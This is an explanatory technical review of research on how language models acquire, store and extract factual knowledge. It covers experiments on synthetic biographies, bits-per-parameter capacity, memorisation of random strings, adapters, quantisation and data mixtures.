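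Mixed training works, but the model learns in an unusual order. Allen-Zhu and Li tracked accuracy on both halves during training. The model's answers about the quizzed half improved quickly, followed by its predictions on the same people's biographies. It learned the biographies of the unquizzed half only much later, and then its answers about them began to improve too. The model seems to have learned facts from the questions and then matched them to the biographies, which Allen-Zhu and Li compare to studying for the test.

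The training mixture was also unusual, because four fifths of the text was questions and answers. A smaller share gave lower accuracy, especially when the biographies were less varied. By comparison, the original Llama took 2 per cent of its training tokens from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. The 86.6 per cent accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a few questions in an ordinary mixture would achieve.

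The difference between the two orders also appears in larger models that already know English. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, trained three such models, of about 3 to 4 billion parameters, on facts about 10,000 invented people. Mixed training scored more than 38 points higher than two-stage training on questions about the half of the people not quizzed in training, although models trained either way had learned the biographies.

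Zhang and colleagues also looked at why mixed training led to better recall. A model builds one internal vector when a biography is about to give someone's job, and another when a question asks for it. After mixed training of a Llama model, these two vectors were similar enough for successful recall for 76 per cent of people, against 20 per cent after two-stage training. A simple decoder fitted to the question vectors could read many jobs from the two-stage model's biography vectors but not from its question vectors, so the model had stored many of the jobs but did not retrieve them when asked. Mixed training has to reduce the errors on biographies and questions together. For people whose facts the model recalled correctly, the two kinds of text pushed the vectors in nearly the same direction throughout training.

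### Five biographies instead of one

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested remedies that don't require questions in the training text. They went back to the two-stage order and changed only the biographies, by writing several versions with different templates, shuffling the sentences, or replacing every pronoun with the full name. All three changes generally helped.

| bioS biographies for each person | Accuracy on the unquizzed half after fine-tuning (per cent) |
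|---|---|
| One, attributes in the standard order | 9.7 |
| One, sentences shuffled once | 4.4 |
| Same sentences in five shuffled orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, standard order | 41 |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6 |

The number of training steps was the same in each case, so a person with five biographies had about as many exposures as a person with one, but each version appeared about 108 times instead of 540. The improvement must therefore come from the variety. Shuffling a single biography once lowered accuracy slightly, probably because it gives each person a different order without adding a second version for comparison. Even translating the biographies into French raised accuracy to about 40 per cent.

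### How varied wording moves a fact onto the name

To find out what the variety changes inside the model, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are small classifiers that try to read a fact from a model's internal vectors. Their position probe works as follows:

1. Freeze the trained model and give it a biography.
2. Stop just before an attribute, for example at the "at" before "Meta Platforms", and take the last layer's vector for that token. A biography has six such stopping points.
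3. Train a linear classifier to predict each of the six attributes from this vector, including those that the biography has not reached yet. The embedding table may change slightly, but the rest of the model stays fixed.
4. Test the classifier on people it was not trained on.

In the model trained on single biographies, the probe for the employer was about 2 per cent accurate at every stopping point before the employer's own, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent. By that point the model had processed the name, birth date, birth city, university and subject. It had apparently learned something like "a person born on October 2, 1996, who studied Communications at MIT, works at Meta", which is enough to recite the biography but not to answer a question that includes only the name.

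With five varied and shuffled biographies, the probes found all six attributes with nearly 100 per cent accuracy at the earliest stopping point, before any of them had appeared. Shuffling explains much of this, because if the university sometimes comes after the employer, the model cannot rely on it to predict the employer, but it can rely on the name, which always comes first.

Another dataset supports this explanation. It kept the sentences in three pairs and shuffled only the order of the pairs. The employer, for example, always came just before the work city. The probe predicted the work city much better after the employer had appeared than before, even though each person had two differently worded biographies. The model had tied the city partly to the company instead of the person.

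The position probe could also be picking up clues from phrases such as "was born on". Allen-Zhu and Li therefore added a query probe, which gives the model only a full name between a start and an end marker and reads the vector at the end marker. Across datasets, its accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions after fine-tuning. When the probe could not recover an attribute from the name alone, none of the fine-tuning settings they tried enabled the model to answer questions about it reliably.

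A model that reads text in both directions has a similar problem. A version of BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, answered questions about birth dates and subjects of study but did poorly on most other attributes. The easiest clue to a hidden "Bellevue" is the "WA" next to it, so the model learned to connect the city with the state, and training did little to connect either with the person.

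The phrase "on the name" is still a slight simplification. When Zhang and colleagues trained probes on their own models, the probes were much less accurate with the name alone than with the name and words identifying the attribute, such as "was involved in work as". For jobs, the name and these words gave the mixed-trained Llama model 82 per cent of the accuracy it had with all the preceding text, compared with 48 per cent for the two-stage model.

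### When rote learning is enough

One result appears to contradict all this. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) made existing models memorise invented facts in a single fixed form, with a meaningless token between the two names, as in "Gene Finley", token, "Cody Ross". They then fine-tuned the models on half of the facts, phrased as questions such as who Gene Finley's mother is. After one pass through 50 facts with one wording of the question, a model with 1.5 billion parameters correctly answered 76 per cent of questions about facts that were absent from fine-tuning. Accuracy was higher when the models had repeated the facts more often in the memorising stage. For facts about authors, tested with the question wording used in fine-tuning, it rose from 38 per cent after three memorising passes to 100 per cent after 20.

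The two findings are probably compatible. In Wu's data the answer comes straight after the name and a token that identifies the relation, so the model has no birth date or university to rely on. When Wu and colleagues removed the token and had the model memorise bare pairs of names, it could not answer questions about the remaining facts. Birth dates, the one attribute that could be partly extracted in the basic bioS data, also come straight after the name. Other facts between the name and the answer therefore seem to prevent extraction, and repetition does no harm without them. Wu's task was also easier because there were only 100 facts for each relation and the models had already learned what a question about someone's mother means.

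### Well-documented people help the others

Nobody can rewrite every page about every obscure person, but doing so may not be necessary. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities. The original 100,000 people still had only one biography each, with its sentences shuffled once. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent on bioS and, in a similar experiment, from 10.0 to 76.3 per cent on bioR. The probes showed that the model also stored these people's attributes closer to their names.

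The extra text has to resemble the biographies to help much. Adding Wikipedia and books instead of celebrities' biographies improved the model's English but hardly helped it answer the questions. The benefit was also smaller when the two groups' biographies differed in format, for example when only the celebrities' sentences were shuffled.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation in *How do language models learn facts?* They generated a new biography each time a person came up, and held back some templates for each person as a test, so that reciting a training sentence would not count as knowledge. Their models, most with 44 million parameters, quickly learned which values are common for each attribute. They then stopped improving for a long time, performing no better than a model that has no information about individuals. They learned facts about individuals,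 such as where each person was born, only after this plateau. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

During the plateau, the model learns which words to attend to when predicting a fact. Until it attends to the person's name when predicting a birthplace, the corrections from wrong predictions are spread over irrelevant words. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by training a new model using the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

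If a few people appear often, the model can form this connection sooner, and the connection then works for everyone else. When the probability of the i-th person appearing was proportional to i^(−α), the plateau was shortest for α between 0.6 and 0.8. At higher α, the model probably overfitted the most frequent people. Training on a small group and then on everyone worked even better when there were many people to learn. The celebrity effect might be weaker in this setting because Zucchet and colleagues never repeated a biography, while the less famous people in Part 3.1 had only one biography each.

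In these experiments, as soon as a model began to learn facts about the people in its training data, it also began to give confident, wrong attributes for people who were not in that data. Fine-tuning the trained model on new people erased much of what it had learned about the original people within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning text prevented only part of the loss. The damage is probably in the MLPs that store the associations, because the attention patterns barely changed and a small network without attention lost its facts in much the same way.

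### From templates to realistic text

The invented biographies differ from real knowledge in several ways. Apart from the work city, the attributes are independent, whereas a real person's employer is often related to what they studied. The training and test questions share the same six wordings, so the main results test generalisation to new people but not to new wordings. A typical fact in web text will also have far fewer than 540 exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results with 20 million people and billion-parameter models, which makes size less of a concern, but the text still consisted of biographies.

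FictionalQA has more natural text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, invent events, make a fact sheet for each, and write each event up as news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. In one example, a "Ring of Silence Protocol" is first tested at Lake Ypsilon. They tested models only on questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the documents.

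They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on documents covering two thirds of the events, then tested it on four-option multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy rose from 31.9 to 45.3 per cent on those events and from 30.5 to 43.4 per cent on the remaining third, which the documents did not cover. Only about half a percentage point of the improvement was therefore specific to the events in training, and the rest must have come from something the documents had in common.

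Part of the explanation is that the wrong option "Western and Eastern" appeared in nearly a third of the test questions. In about a quarter of the training questions that the model newly got right, it had originally chosen this option and had merely learned to reject it. Without the unseen events, the experiment would have looked like a clear case of learning facts from documents. The finding that the model learned more from documents than from fact sheets is also less certain than it looks, because there were far fewer fact sheets and the model saw each one many more times. The comparison cannot separate the effect of this repetition from the effect of less variety.

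Developers have nevertheless taken up rewriting. Allen-Zhu and Li recommended it for rare but important facts, and noted that a small model can do it because rephrasing a text doesn't require knowledge of the facts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that continuing to train a model on a small collection of documents is ineffective, and that generating a larger collection from them first works better. *SPA* (2026) takes the same approach for specialist subjects. *DKL* (2026) describes something close to the celebrity effect within a single book, where adding generated questions about chapters 1 to 3 also improved performance on chapters 4 and 5.

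*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), citing *Physics of Language Models*, tests rewritten text and generated questions on a production model. In a short training run, the model's score on a test of factual questions rose by about 3 points when these methods were extended from encyclopedias and similar sources to a broader set of web documents. This is much less than the gains on bioS, as one would expect if many facts on the web already appear in several wordings. Rewriting a document usually means the model sees each fact more often as well as in more wordings, so the 3 points may not all be due to the wording.

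A model that can answer a direct question about a fact may still be unable to use that fact to answer other questions. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six models on questions about biomedical and academic facts that the models mostly did not already know. One fact might name a gene expressed in embryos, and another might name a drug that targets this gene. The models recalled at least 97 per cent of the individual facts, but they correctly answered only 5 to 18 per cent of the questions that required two of them, such as which drug targets the genes expressed in embryos.

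Dai and colleagues then copied the vector for the name in the question from one layer of the model into another, without adding any information. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions rose to between 2.2 and 6.2 times its previous level, a larger gain than from prompting the models to reason in steps. This is an upper limit, because finding the best layers requires knowing the right answers. They also developed a method that does not need the answers at test time. During fine-tuning, they trained a middle layer's vector for the name to resemble the one in a later layer, where the fact was already available. This improved two-step accuracy in all four models tested and nearly doubled it in a Qwen model.

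## How many bits of knowledge a parameter holds

Invented biographies can also show how much a model can learn in total, because each person adds a known number of bits. In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to half a billion parameters on as many as 20 million invented people, and the best of them stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter. This figure depends on how often each fact appears in training, although other researchers often treat it as a constant. A later experiment with random text gave 3.6 bits per parameter.

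### Two bits after a thousand exposures

Most of the models follow the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with a newer method of encoding token positions. Each exposure to a person used a newly generated biography, so a thousand exposures involved about a thousand different texts. Allen-Zhu and Li wanted to imitate well-known facts, since a single pass through Wikipedia might include a thousand statements that Washington, D.C. is the capital of the United States.

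The capacity ratio is calculated from the summed loss on the tokens of names and values. Suppose a model gives Anya Forger's birth month a probability of 0.9, then the day 0.8 and the year 0.5. The whole date has a probability of 0.36, which is a loss of about 1.5 bits, so the model is counted as storing about 14.6 of the date's 16 bits. Because the losses are added instead of averaged, the result does not depend on how many tokens a date or a university's name takes up.

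A low capacity ratio can simply mean that a model is larger than its data require. The biographies of 100,000 people hold about 5.8 million bits, so a model with 58 million parameters that knows all of them still has a ratio of only 0.1. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore trained models of different sizes and looked for the highest ratio. After 1,000 exposures, the peak was at least 2 bits per parameter on datasets ranging from 10,000 to 10 million people, and no model exceeded 2.3. Models that had to store no more than 1.8 bits per parameter learned their data almost perfectly, which gives a rule for choosing a size:

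parameters needed ≈ bits of knowledge / 1.8

For example, facts about 10 million people contain 51.6 bits per person, with 47.6 bits for attributes and log₂(160,000,000 / 10,000,000) = 4 bits for the name. Storing all 516 million bits at 1.8 bits per parameter would need about 287 million parameters. The counting bound alone would allow as few as 32 million parameters of 16 bits each. With only 100 exposures per person, the peak ratio fell to about 1 bit per parameter, so the same facts would need more than 500 million parameters.

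The ratio hardly changed with the shape of the model or the kind of fact. Deep, narrow models did as well as shallow, wide ones, though single-layer models did slightly worse. Another dataset replaced birthplaces and employers with up to 50 numbered IDs per person. Each ID had up to 50 parts, and each part had 10 to 10,000 possible values. The ratio again peaked at 2 bits per parameter or more.

However, the ratio can include facts that a model cannot use. When each person had a single biography, repeated 1,000 times, the ratio still peaked at slightly below 2 bits per parameter, although a model can hardly answer questions about facts it learned this way. After training on varied biographies and fine-tuning, the models could answer questions about nearly everything they had memorised. Only models filled to their storage limit lost accuracy, by a factor of about 1.2.

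Storing facts from varied text also takes little extra capacity. A Llama model wrote 40 versions of each person's biography, with different irrelevant details in each, and models trained on them still stored close to 2 bits of knowledge per parameter at their peak. Developers who rewrite documents to make facts easier to extract therefore don't need a much larger model to store those facts.

### Design matters more for rarer facts

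Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the measurement with other designs. The table compares these designs' capacity ratios, counting all parameters, with that of the GPT-2 design.

| Design | 1,000 exposures | 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 2 bits | about 1 bit |
| Llama or Mistral | about the same | up to 1.3 times lower |
| GPT-2 with MLPs a quarter of the usual size | about the same | about the same |
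| GPT-2 without MLPs | about the same | more than 1.5 times lower |
| GPT-2 with 32 experts | 1.3 times lower | 1.5 times lower |

Models without MLPs still reached about 2 bits per parameter, so attention layers can store facts too, as the proof by Nichani and colleagues suggests. To find out why Llama fell behind at 100 exposures, Allen-Zhu and Li changed it towards GPT-2 one feature at a time. In larger models, they traced the gap to the gated MLP, which computes two versions of its input and multiplies them number by number. The gap disappeared at 1,000 exposures, so gated layers seem to slow learning without reducing capacity.

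Part 4.1 uses biographies of 50,000 to 2 million people as a standard test of architectures. Allen-Zhu fixed the number of exposures at 100, because 1,000 would hide most of the differences. Canon layers are one remedy for slow learning in this test. They add to each token's vector a weighted sum of the vectors of the three tokens before it, and increase the number of parameters by about half a per cent. They raised the capacity of Llama-style models by 10 to 15 per cent, recovering about half of the capacity lost by using gated layers. Standard MLPs would avoid the loss altogether, but gated layers did better when the model had to combine remembered results over several steps.

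Linear models compress the preceding text into a memory of fixed size instead of attending to every earlier token. They stored about 40 per cent more knowledge than Transformers when both had Canon layers, but Transformers could follow chains of steps two to four times as long. A higher capacity ratio therefore does not necessarily make a design better.

The results for mixtures of experts conflict. In Part 3.3, each token used one of the 32 experts in each layer, and so only 8.8 per cent of the model's parameters. If only active parameters could store facts, the ratio per total parameter would have fallen about elevenfold. It fell much less, which agrees with the counting argument. In Part 4.1, however, Allen-Zhu reports that a model with 32 experts may learn ten times less than a dense one at 100 exposures, compared with 1.5 times less in the earlier experiment. Results at 100 exposures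 depend heavily on learning speed, so differences in learning rate or in the design of the experts could explain much of the discrepancy. Canon layers recovered at least half of the loss, which also suggests that the model learned slowly rather than lacked capacity. The factor of 1.3 probably holds only for facts with many exposures.

A looped transformer passes each token through the same block of layers several times, which adds computation but no parameters. *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage* (Piterbarg, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Zhu and colleagues that models with equal numbers of parameters store essentially the same amount of knowledge however often they loop. The paper's own experiment examines how fast models learn biographies containing 33.4 bits per person. After a little under half of the full training budget, a model always trained with four loops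 had learned many of the facts, but its recall collapsed when it was tested with many more loops. A test of such a model can therefore miss facts that its parameters hold.

### Would Wikipedia and the textbooks fit?

At 2 bits each, 7 billion parameters hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. Wikipedia had 4.5 billion words in early 2024. They used the catalogues of three large publishers to estimate that there are at most 100,000 textbooks of 160,000 words each, or 16 billion words. Their claim therefore holds only if the total of 20.5 billion words contains less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word on average, which they did not measure.

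The exact wording would not fit. Piterbarg and colleagues trained a model with about a billion parameters on filtered web text and reached a loss of 2.5, so each token carried more than 3 bits. At that rate, 20.5 billion words hold more than 60 billion bits, though a stronger model would lower that figure.

"Knowledge" must therefore be defined much more narrowly, as distinct facts. Each fact counts once, however many books repeat it, and contributes only the bits that a reader could not have guessed. One of the invented biographies, Anya Forger's, has 54 words and 47.6 bits of attributes, or about 0.9 bits per word. At that density, Wikipedia and the textbooks would hold 18 billion bits, which is more than 7 billion parameters can store.

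Real text is probably less dense. Textbooks overlap a lot, and real facts are easier to guess than random ones. For example, someone born in Kentucky very likely spoke English. But textbooks also teach methods, such as how to solve an equation, which triples of name, attribute and value don't capture. The claim is plausible if methods don't count as knowledge, but if they do, this formula can't be used to check it.

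The number of exposures is a more serious problem, because much of Wikipedia concerns obscure people and places, and a fact about one of them may appear far fewer than 1,000 times in training. At 100 exposures, the same model would hold about 7 billion bits, or 5.4 billion if it used gated layers, and unrelated text in the training mixture can reduce this further. The claim is safer for Wikipedia alone. Even at 0.9 bits per word, its facts come to about 4 billion bits, which would fit in the model at 100 exposures under the conditions of Part 3.3.

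### Random strings and 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure everything a model retains about its training text, whether or not it is a fact. Their difficulty is that a model can predict a passage well without having stored it. If the training data include the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" with its 31-digit answer, a model that can multiply may give the right digits anyway. They therefore compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the kind of text in question:

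unintended memorisation of a passage = bits needed to encode it with the reference model − bits needed with both models

A model that gives a passage the probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits. When a trained model and a reference model are both available, the encoding uses whichever gives the passage the higher probability. If the passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 140 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 60 bits of it. If the passage takes 230 bits with the trained model, the encoding uses the reference model instead, and the trained model has memorised none of it.

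For ordinary text, the measured amount of memorisation depends on which reference model is used. Random strings avoid this problem because there is nothing general to learn about them. Morris and colleagues used strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. If a trained model can encode a string in fewer than 704 bits, the difference must be information that the model stored about that string.

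They trained GPT-2-style models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. The models memorised small datasets completely, but as the datasets grew, the total number of memorised bits levelled off at roughly 3.6 per parameter. The average was 3.51 with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added only 9 per cent. They tested the figure by using it to predict how much models would memorise with other string lengths and vocabularies, and the predictions were off by less than 2 per cent on average. Like the figure from the biographies, this is a lower limit on what the parameters could hold, because training may not find the best values for them.

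### What happens when the model is full

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with deduplicated web text. As the dataset approached the model's capacity, predictions on unseen text got worse. When the dataset grew beyond that capacity, predictions improved quickly and the model memorised less about each passage. They suggest this may be because a model without room for every passage has to store what the passages have in common. The turning point came at larger datasets for larger models, which supports this explanation. But the experiment compared models trained on datasets of different sizes, so it does not show that a single model memorises first and generalises later in training.

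The web-text models also show why reciting a passage is weak evidence of memorisation. Given the first 32 tokens of a training passage, models trained on very small datasets could always produce the rest. With larger datasets, the success rate fell until it almost exactly matched the rate for passages the models had never seen, so the remaining successes came from predictable text.

A model trained on more text than it could store still memorised some passages. Unusual words made this more likely. In one mostly English dataset, 17 of the 20 most memorised passages contained text in other languages. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage when given a single token.

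As the training set grows, the amount a model memorises of a typical passage soon becomes too small to detect. A common test classifies a passage as training data if the model's loss on it is low. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the test's success from the model's capacity and the size of the dataset, then checked it on models with 124 million and 1.6 billion parameters. Most predictions were close, but in one case the formula predicted a score of 0.75 for the smaller model and the test scored only 0.66 (0.5 is chance). The formula predicts that the test does no better than chance when a model has 100 or more training tokens per parameter. The 32-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model was trained on nearly 700 tokens per parameter.

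### Why 2 and 3.6 do not contradict each other

Allen-Zhu and Li measured the 2 bits in models trained with 16-bit numbers, and separately tested quantisation, which rounds parameters to fewer bits. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference partly to method, mistakenly writing that Part 3.3 estimated its 2 bits through quantisation.

A more important difference is that the total for random strings includes every memorised bit, while the total for biographies includes only names and attribute values, even though a model may also memorise the wording. When each person has one fixed biography, it takes about 43 bits to specify which of 50 templates each of the six sentences uses and what order the sentences come in. This is nearly as much information as the attributes contain. A model that stored almost 2 bits of facts per parameter and also memorised all the wording would hold more than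 3 bits per parameter in total.

*Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) applied both ways of counting to the same models. One model had ternary parameters, which can only be −1, 0 or 1 apart from a shared scale. It scored 0.34 bits per parameter by the capacity ratio and 0.56 by a version of the measure that Morris and colleagues use. The second figure is about 1.6 times the first, close to the ratio between 3.6 and 2, but this is a single model with unusually coarse parameters.

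Wording cannot fully explain the difference. In the main biography experiments the text was new each time, so there was no fixed wording to memorise, yet the peak was only slightly higher than with fixed biographies. The amount of training also differed. A dataset just large enough to fill one of the random-string models, with 6.9 million parameters, has about 36,000 strings, and the model would have seen each string more than 50,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each biography.

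The capacity ratio is the better guide to how many facts a model could know, and 1 bit per parameter is more realistic than 2 for facts that are not very common. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is more relevant to how much private or copyrighted text a model could retain, because exact wording matters there.

### How much an adapter holds

Companies often share only an adapter, the set of parameters that LoRA adds to a model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured how much an adapter can reveal about its training data by having it memorise the same kind of random strings. On a small model with 2.2 million parameters, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Training all the model's parameters gave 3.95 bits per parameter, in line with the earlier result for 32-bit numbers.

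The models needed long training to reach these values. Full fine-tuning gave only 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, against 3.95 after 256,000, and the adapters were still gaining 2 to 7 per cent with each doubling of training steps. On Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, where long training takes more compute, the smallest LoRA adapters reached 2.0 to 2.5 bits and were still improving.

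The location of an adapter mattered as well as its size. Of three adapters with about 37,000 parameters each, the one on the MLPs stored 3.06 bits per parameter, the one on both the MLPs and attention stored 2.99, and the one on attention alone stored 2.03. On the smaller Qwen model, the MLP adapter stored more than four times as much as the attention adapter. Models without MLPs reached about 2 bits in Part 3.3, but training adjusted every layer of those models, whereas an attention adapter has to work through MLPs and an output layer that it cannot change.

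Tan and colleagues also found that the fixed scale of a model's output scores can greatly limit how much an adapter stores. On a model with random parameters, an adapter stored just 0.71 bits per parameter, because the model's output scores were so small that no token could get a probability above about 2 per cent, whatever the adapter did. When they added a single trainable number that multiplied all the scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, more than on a trained model with the same addition. The low first result therefore doesn't show that adapters need the knowledge of a trained model.

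The training method affects how much of this capacity is used. Tan and colleagues taught an adapter three-digit addition using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the answers in the training data. In GRPO, it writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. At equal accuracy, supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples. When some of the training answers contained two-digit secrets, supervised fine-tuning stored 92 per cent of the secret bits and GRPO stored none, because the model rarely wrote a secret by chance and so wasn't rewarded for it.

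### Fewer bits in each parameter

Developers often round a trained model's parameters to fewer bits to save memory. In Part 3.3, rounding from 16 bits to 8 had no noticeable effect, even on models that already stored 2 bits per parameter, so these models used at least a quarter of the 8-bit maximum. Rounding to 4 bits lowered the peak to 0.7 bits per parameter, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that good 4-bit models might also need to be trained at low precision.

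Paudel and Sheshappanavar tested this on the same kind of biographies, giving each model slightly more facts than it could store. They also compared two schedules for the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. The standard schedule lowers the rate gradually throughout training, while the alternative holds it steady until the last tenth of training and then lowers it. The table gives bits of knowledge per parameter for models with about 27 million parameters. The right-hand column shows the effect of rounding a trained 16-bit model with GPTQ, the method from Part 3.3.

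| Precision | Standard schedule | Short final decrease | Rounded after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.72 | 1.64 | – |
| 8-bit | 1.59 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 4-bit | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| 3-bit | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Ternary | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.00 |

Training at 4 bits clearly worked better than rounding to 4 bits afterwards. The rounded models stored much less than the 0.7 bits per parameter reported in Part 3.3, perhaps because they were already overfull. With the short final decrease, a 4-bit model stored 0.31 bits of knowledge per bit of memory, compared with 0.21 for an 8-bit model. A larger 4-bit model might therefore hold more facts than a smaller 8-bit one in the same amount of memory, although the largest model tested had only about 50 million parameters.

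Under the standard schedule, the ternary models first learned many facts and then appeared to lose most of them. The loss barely showed in perplexity, which was 1.6 times that of the 16-bit model, while the capacity ratio was 11 times lower. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced the collapse to one token, the birth month, which these models never learned to predict. When the learning rate stayed in a certain range for too long, the output weights for the twelve months kept growing, and the models became extremely confident in months that were usually wrong. Removing the month from the biographies, or making it predictable from the person's first name, prevented the collapse.

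In one collapsed model, the loss on the month was 15.8, compared with 2.5 for guessing. The capacity formula therefore subtracts about 19 bits per person from the model's score for everything else, even though its predictions of days, years and cities had hardly changed. The model scored 0.10 bits per parameter by the capacity ratio, or 0.18 if negative scores for attributes are counted as zero. By the compression measure it scored 0.56, the same as before the collapse. The compression measure did fall for some other collapsed models, in a few cases below zero, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge the models actually lost.

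## How the rest of the training mixture changes what is stored

The models in the previous section trained only on biographies, but text dense with facts is a small part of ordinary training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, note that Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1 per cent of the training tokens of OLMo 2, an open model family, and that web pages supply over 95 per cent. The other text can slow the learning of facts and take up parameters that would otherwise store them. Experiments with controlled mixtures at least partly separate these two effects.

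### Filler that a model cannot learn

In Part 3.3, Allen-Zhu and Li built a mixture in which one eighth of the tokens came from biographies of "useful" people, whose facts they later measured, and the rest came from biographies of 100 million other people. Each useful person had 100 exposures, as in the runs that stored about 1 bit per parameter, so training took eight times as long as in those runs. The other people appeared too rarely for a model to learn much about them. Allen-Zhu and Li report 0.2 appearances each in a run with 200,000 useful people. The shares of the mixture imply about 1.4, which is still very few.

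| Filler | Exposures of useful facts | Capacity for useful facts, compared with 100 exposures and no filler |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | 20 times lower |
| 100 million people | 300 | 3 times lower |
| 100 million people | 600 | 1.5 times lower |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| 1,000 people, repeated very often | 100 | the same |
| 100 million people, useful text marked | 100 | 2 times lower |
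| 100 million people, useful text marked | 300 | the same |

Every row uses the same baseline, which understates the loss in runs with more exposures. A model with 1,000 exposures and no filler stores about 2 bits per parameter, so the corresponding run with filler stored roughly 2.6 times less than it could have. That run had 80 times as much training as the baseline. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the losses, because Allen-Zhu and Li searched more learning rates for the runs that did badly.

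They describe the damage as slower learning, and the recovery with more exposures supports this. They don't work out the mechanism, but a likely one is that each filler biography produces large errors on details such as the birth date and employer. Training changes the parameters to reduce those errors, but since each person rarely reappears, the changes don't build up into stored facts, and they disturb what the model is learning about the people in the useful data. The plateau that Zucchet and colleagues found may also contribute, since it lengthens with the number of people and this filler adds 100 million.

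Repetitive filler represents facts that the web repeats many times, such as who painted the Mona Lisa. The attributes of a thousand people contain only about 65,000 bits, so a model soon learns them and then makes few errors on them. Including these people might even help, as including celebrities did in Part 3.1.

Repetition can harm a model. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) kept the amount of computation spent on repeated text constant and varied how often the text repeated. A moderately large set repeated a moderate number of times did more damage than a small set repeated many times or a large set repeated a few times. The thousand filler people are at the harmless end of that range. Their wording also varied, whereas the 2026 experiments repeated exact duplicates.

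### Why a marker helps

Putting one special token in front of every useful biography cut the loss of stored knowledge from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The token resembles a domain name such as wikipedia.org at the start of an article. The model is not told in advance that the token marks text worth learning. Putting a unique token on the filler also worked. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model can discover by itself which sources are rich in knowledge and learn from them first.

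A formula in *Steerable by Design* (2026) helps to explain what the marker contributes. When the training data come from several sources, a model that doesn't know the source of a text has to average over them:

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, source) × p(source | context)

where the sum is over sources. In Part 3.3 the useful and filler biographies used the same templates and drew names from the same pool. A model could tell them apart only by recognising the name, which it had not yet learned to do. A marker settles the source at the first token. The model can then presumably make do with general guesses about unmarked people, without weakening its specific predictions about marked ones.

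If this is right, filler that looks different from useful text should do less harm. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, added two kinds of junk to 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text: random sequences of invented words, such as "hqovl", and real web pages with their words shuffled. Models with 15 million parameters predicted ordinary text worse with either kind. The invented words did less harm to larger models trained for longer. At 330 million parameters, shuffled pages improved the predictions, except in the run with eight times as much shuffled as normal text, which was still improving. A shuffled page still contains "France" and "Paris" together, so a model can learn something from it.

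Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can process bad text in components that barely affect how it processes good text. The benefit of shuffled pages vanished on the first token of a document, where the model can't yet tell whether the page is shuffled. This fits the idea that the model has to recognise the source. However, they measured prediction loss, not stored facts. Their result also doesn't justify abandoning filtering today. They project that training on all of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, would beat training on a standard filtered version only at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs.

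### Sudden thresholds in web text

A model can learn a great deal from ordinary web text, unlike either kind of filler. Gu and colleagues mixed web text with invented biographies, each giving five attributes of a person. The wording and sentence order changed at each exposure. The researchers then gave the model the start of a sentence about a person and checked whether it produced the exact value of the attribute.

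When models were trained on 32 billion tokens that included biographies of 320,000 people, accuracy stayed near zero as the models grew from 14 million parameters, then rose quickly above 60 per cent past a threshold size. This threshold was lower when biographies made up a larger share of the tokens. The share also had a threshold. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing when the share was 10 to 25 per cent, and improved steadily only above 30 per cent. For a 410-million-parameter model trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, accuracy rose from near zero at a 30 per cent share to 80 per cent at a 40 per cent share. Similar jumps occurred in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and in a small mathematical task, calculating the slope of a line through two points.

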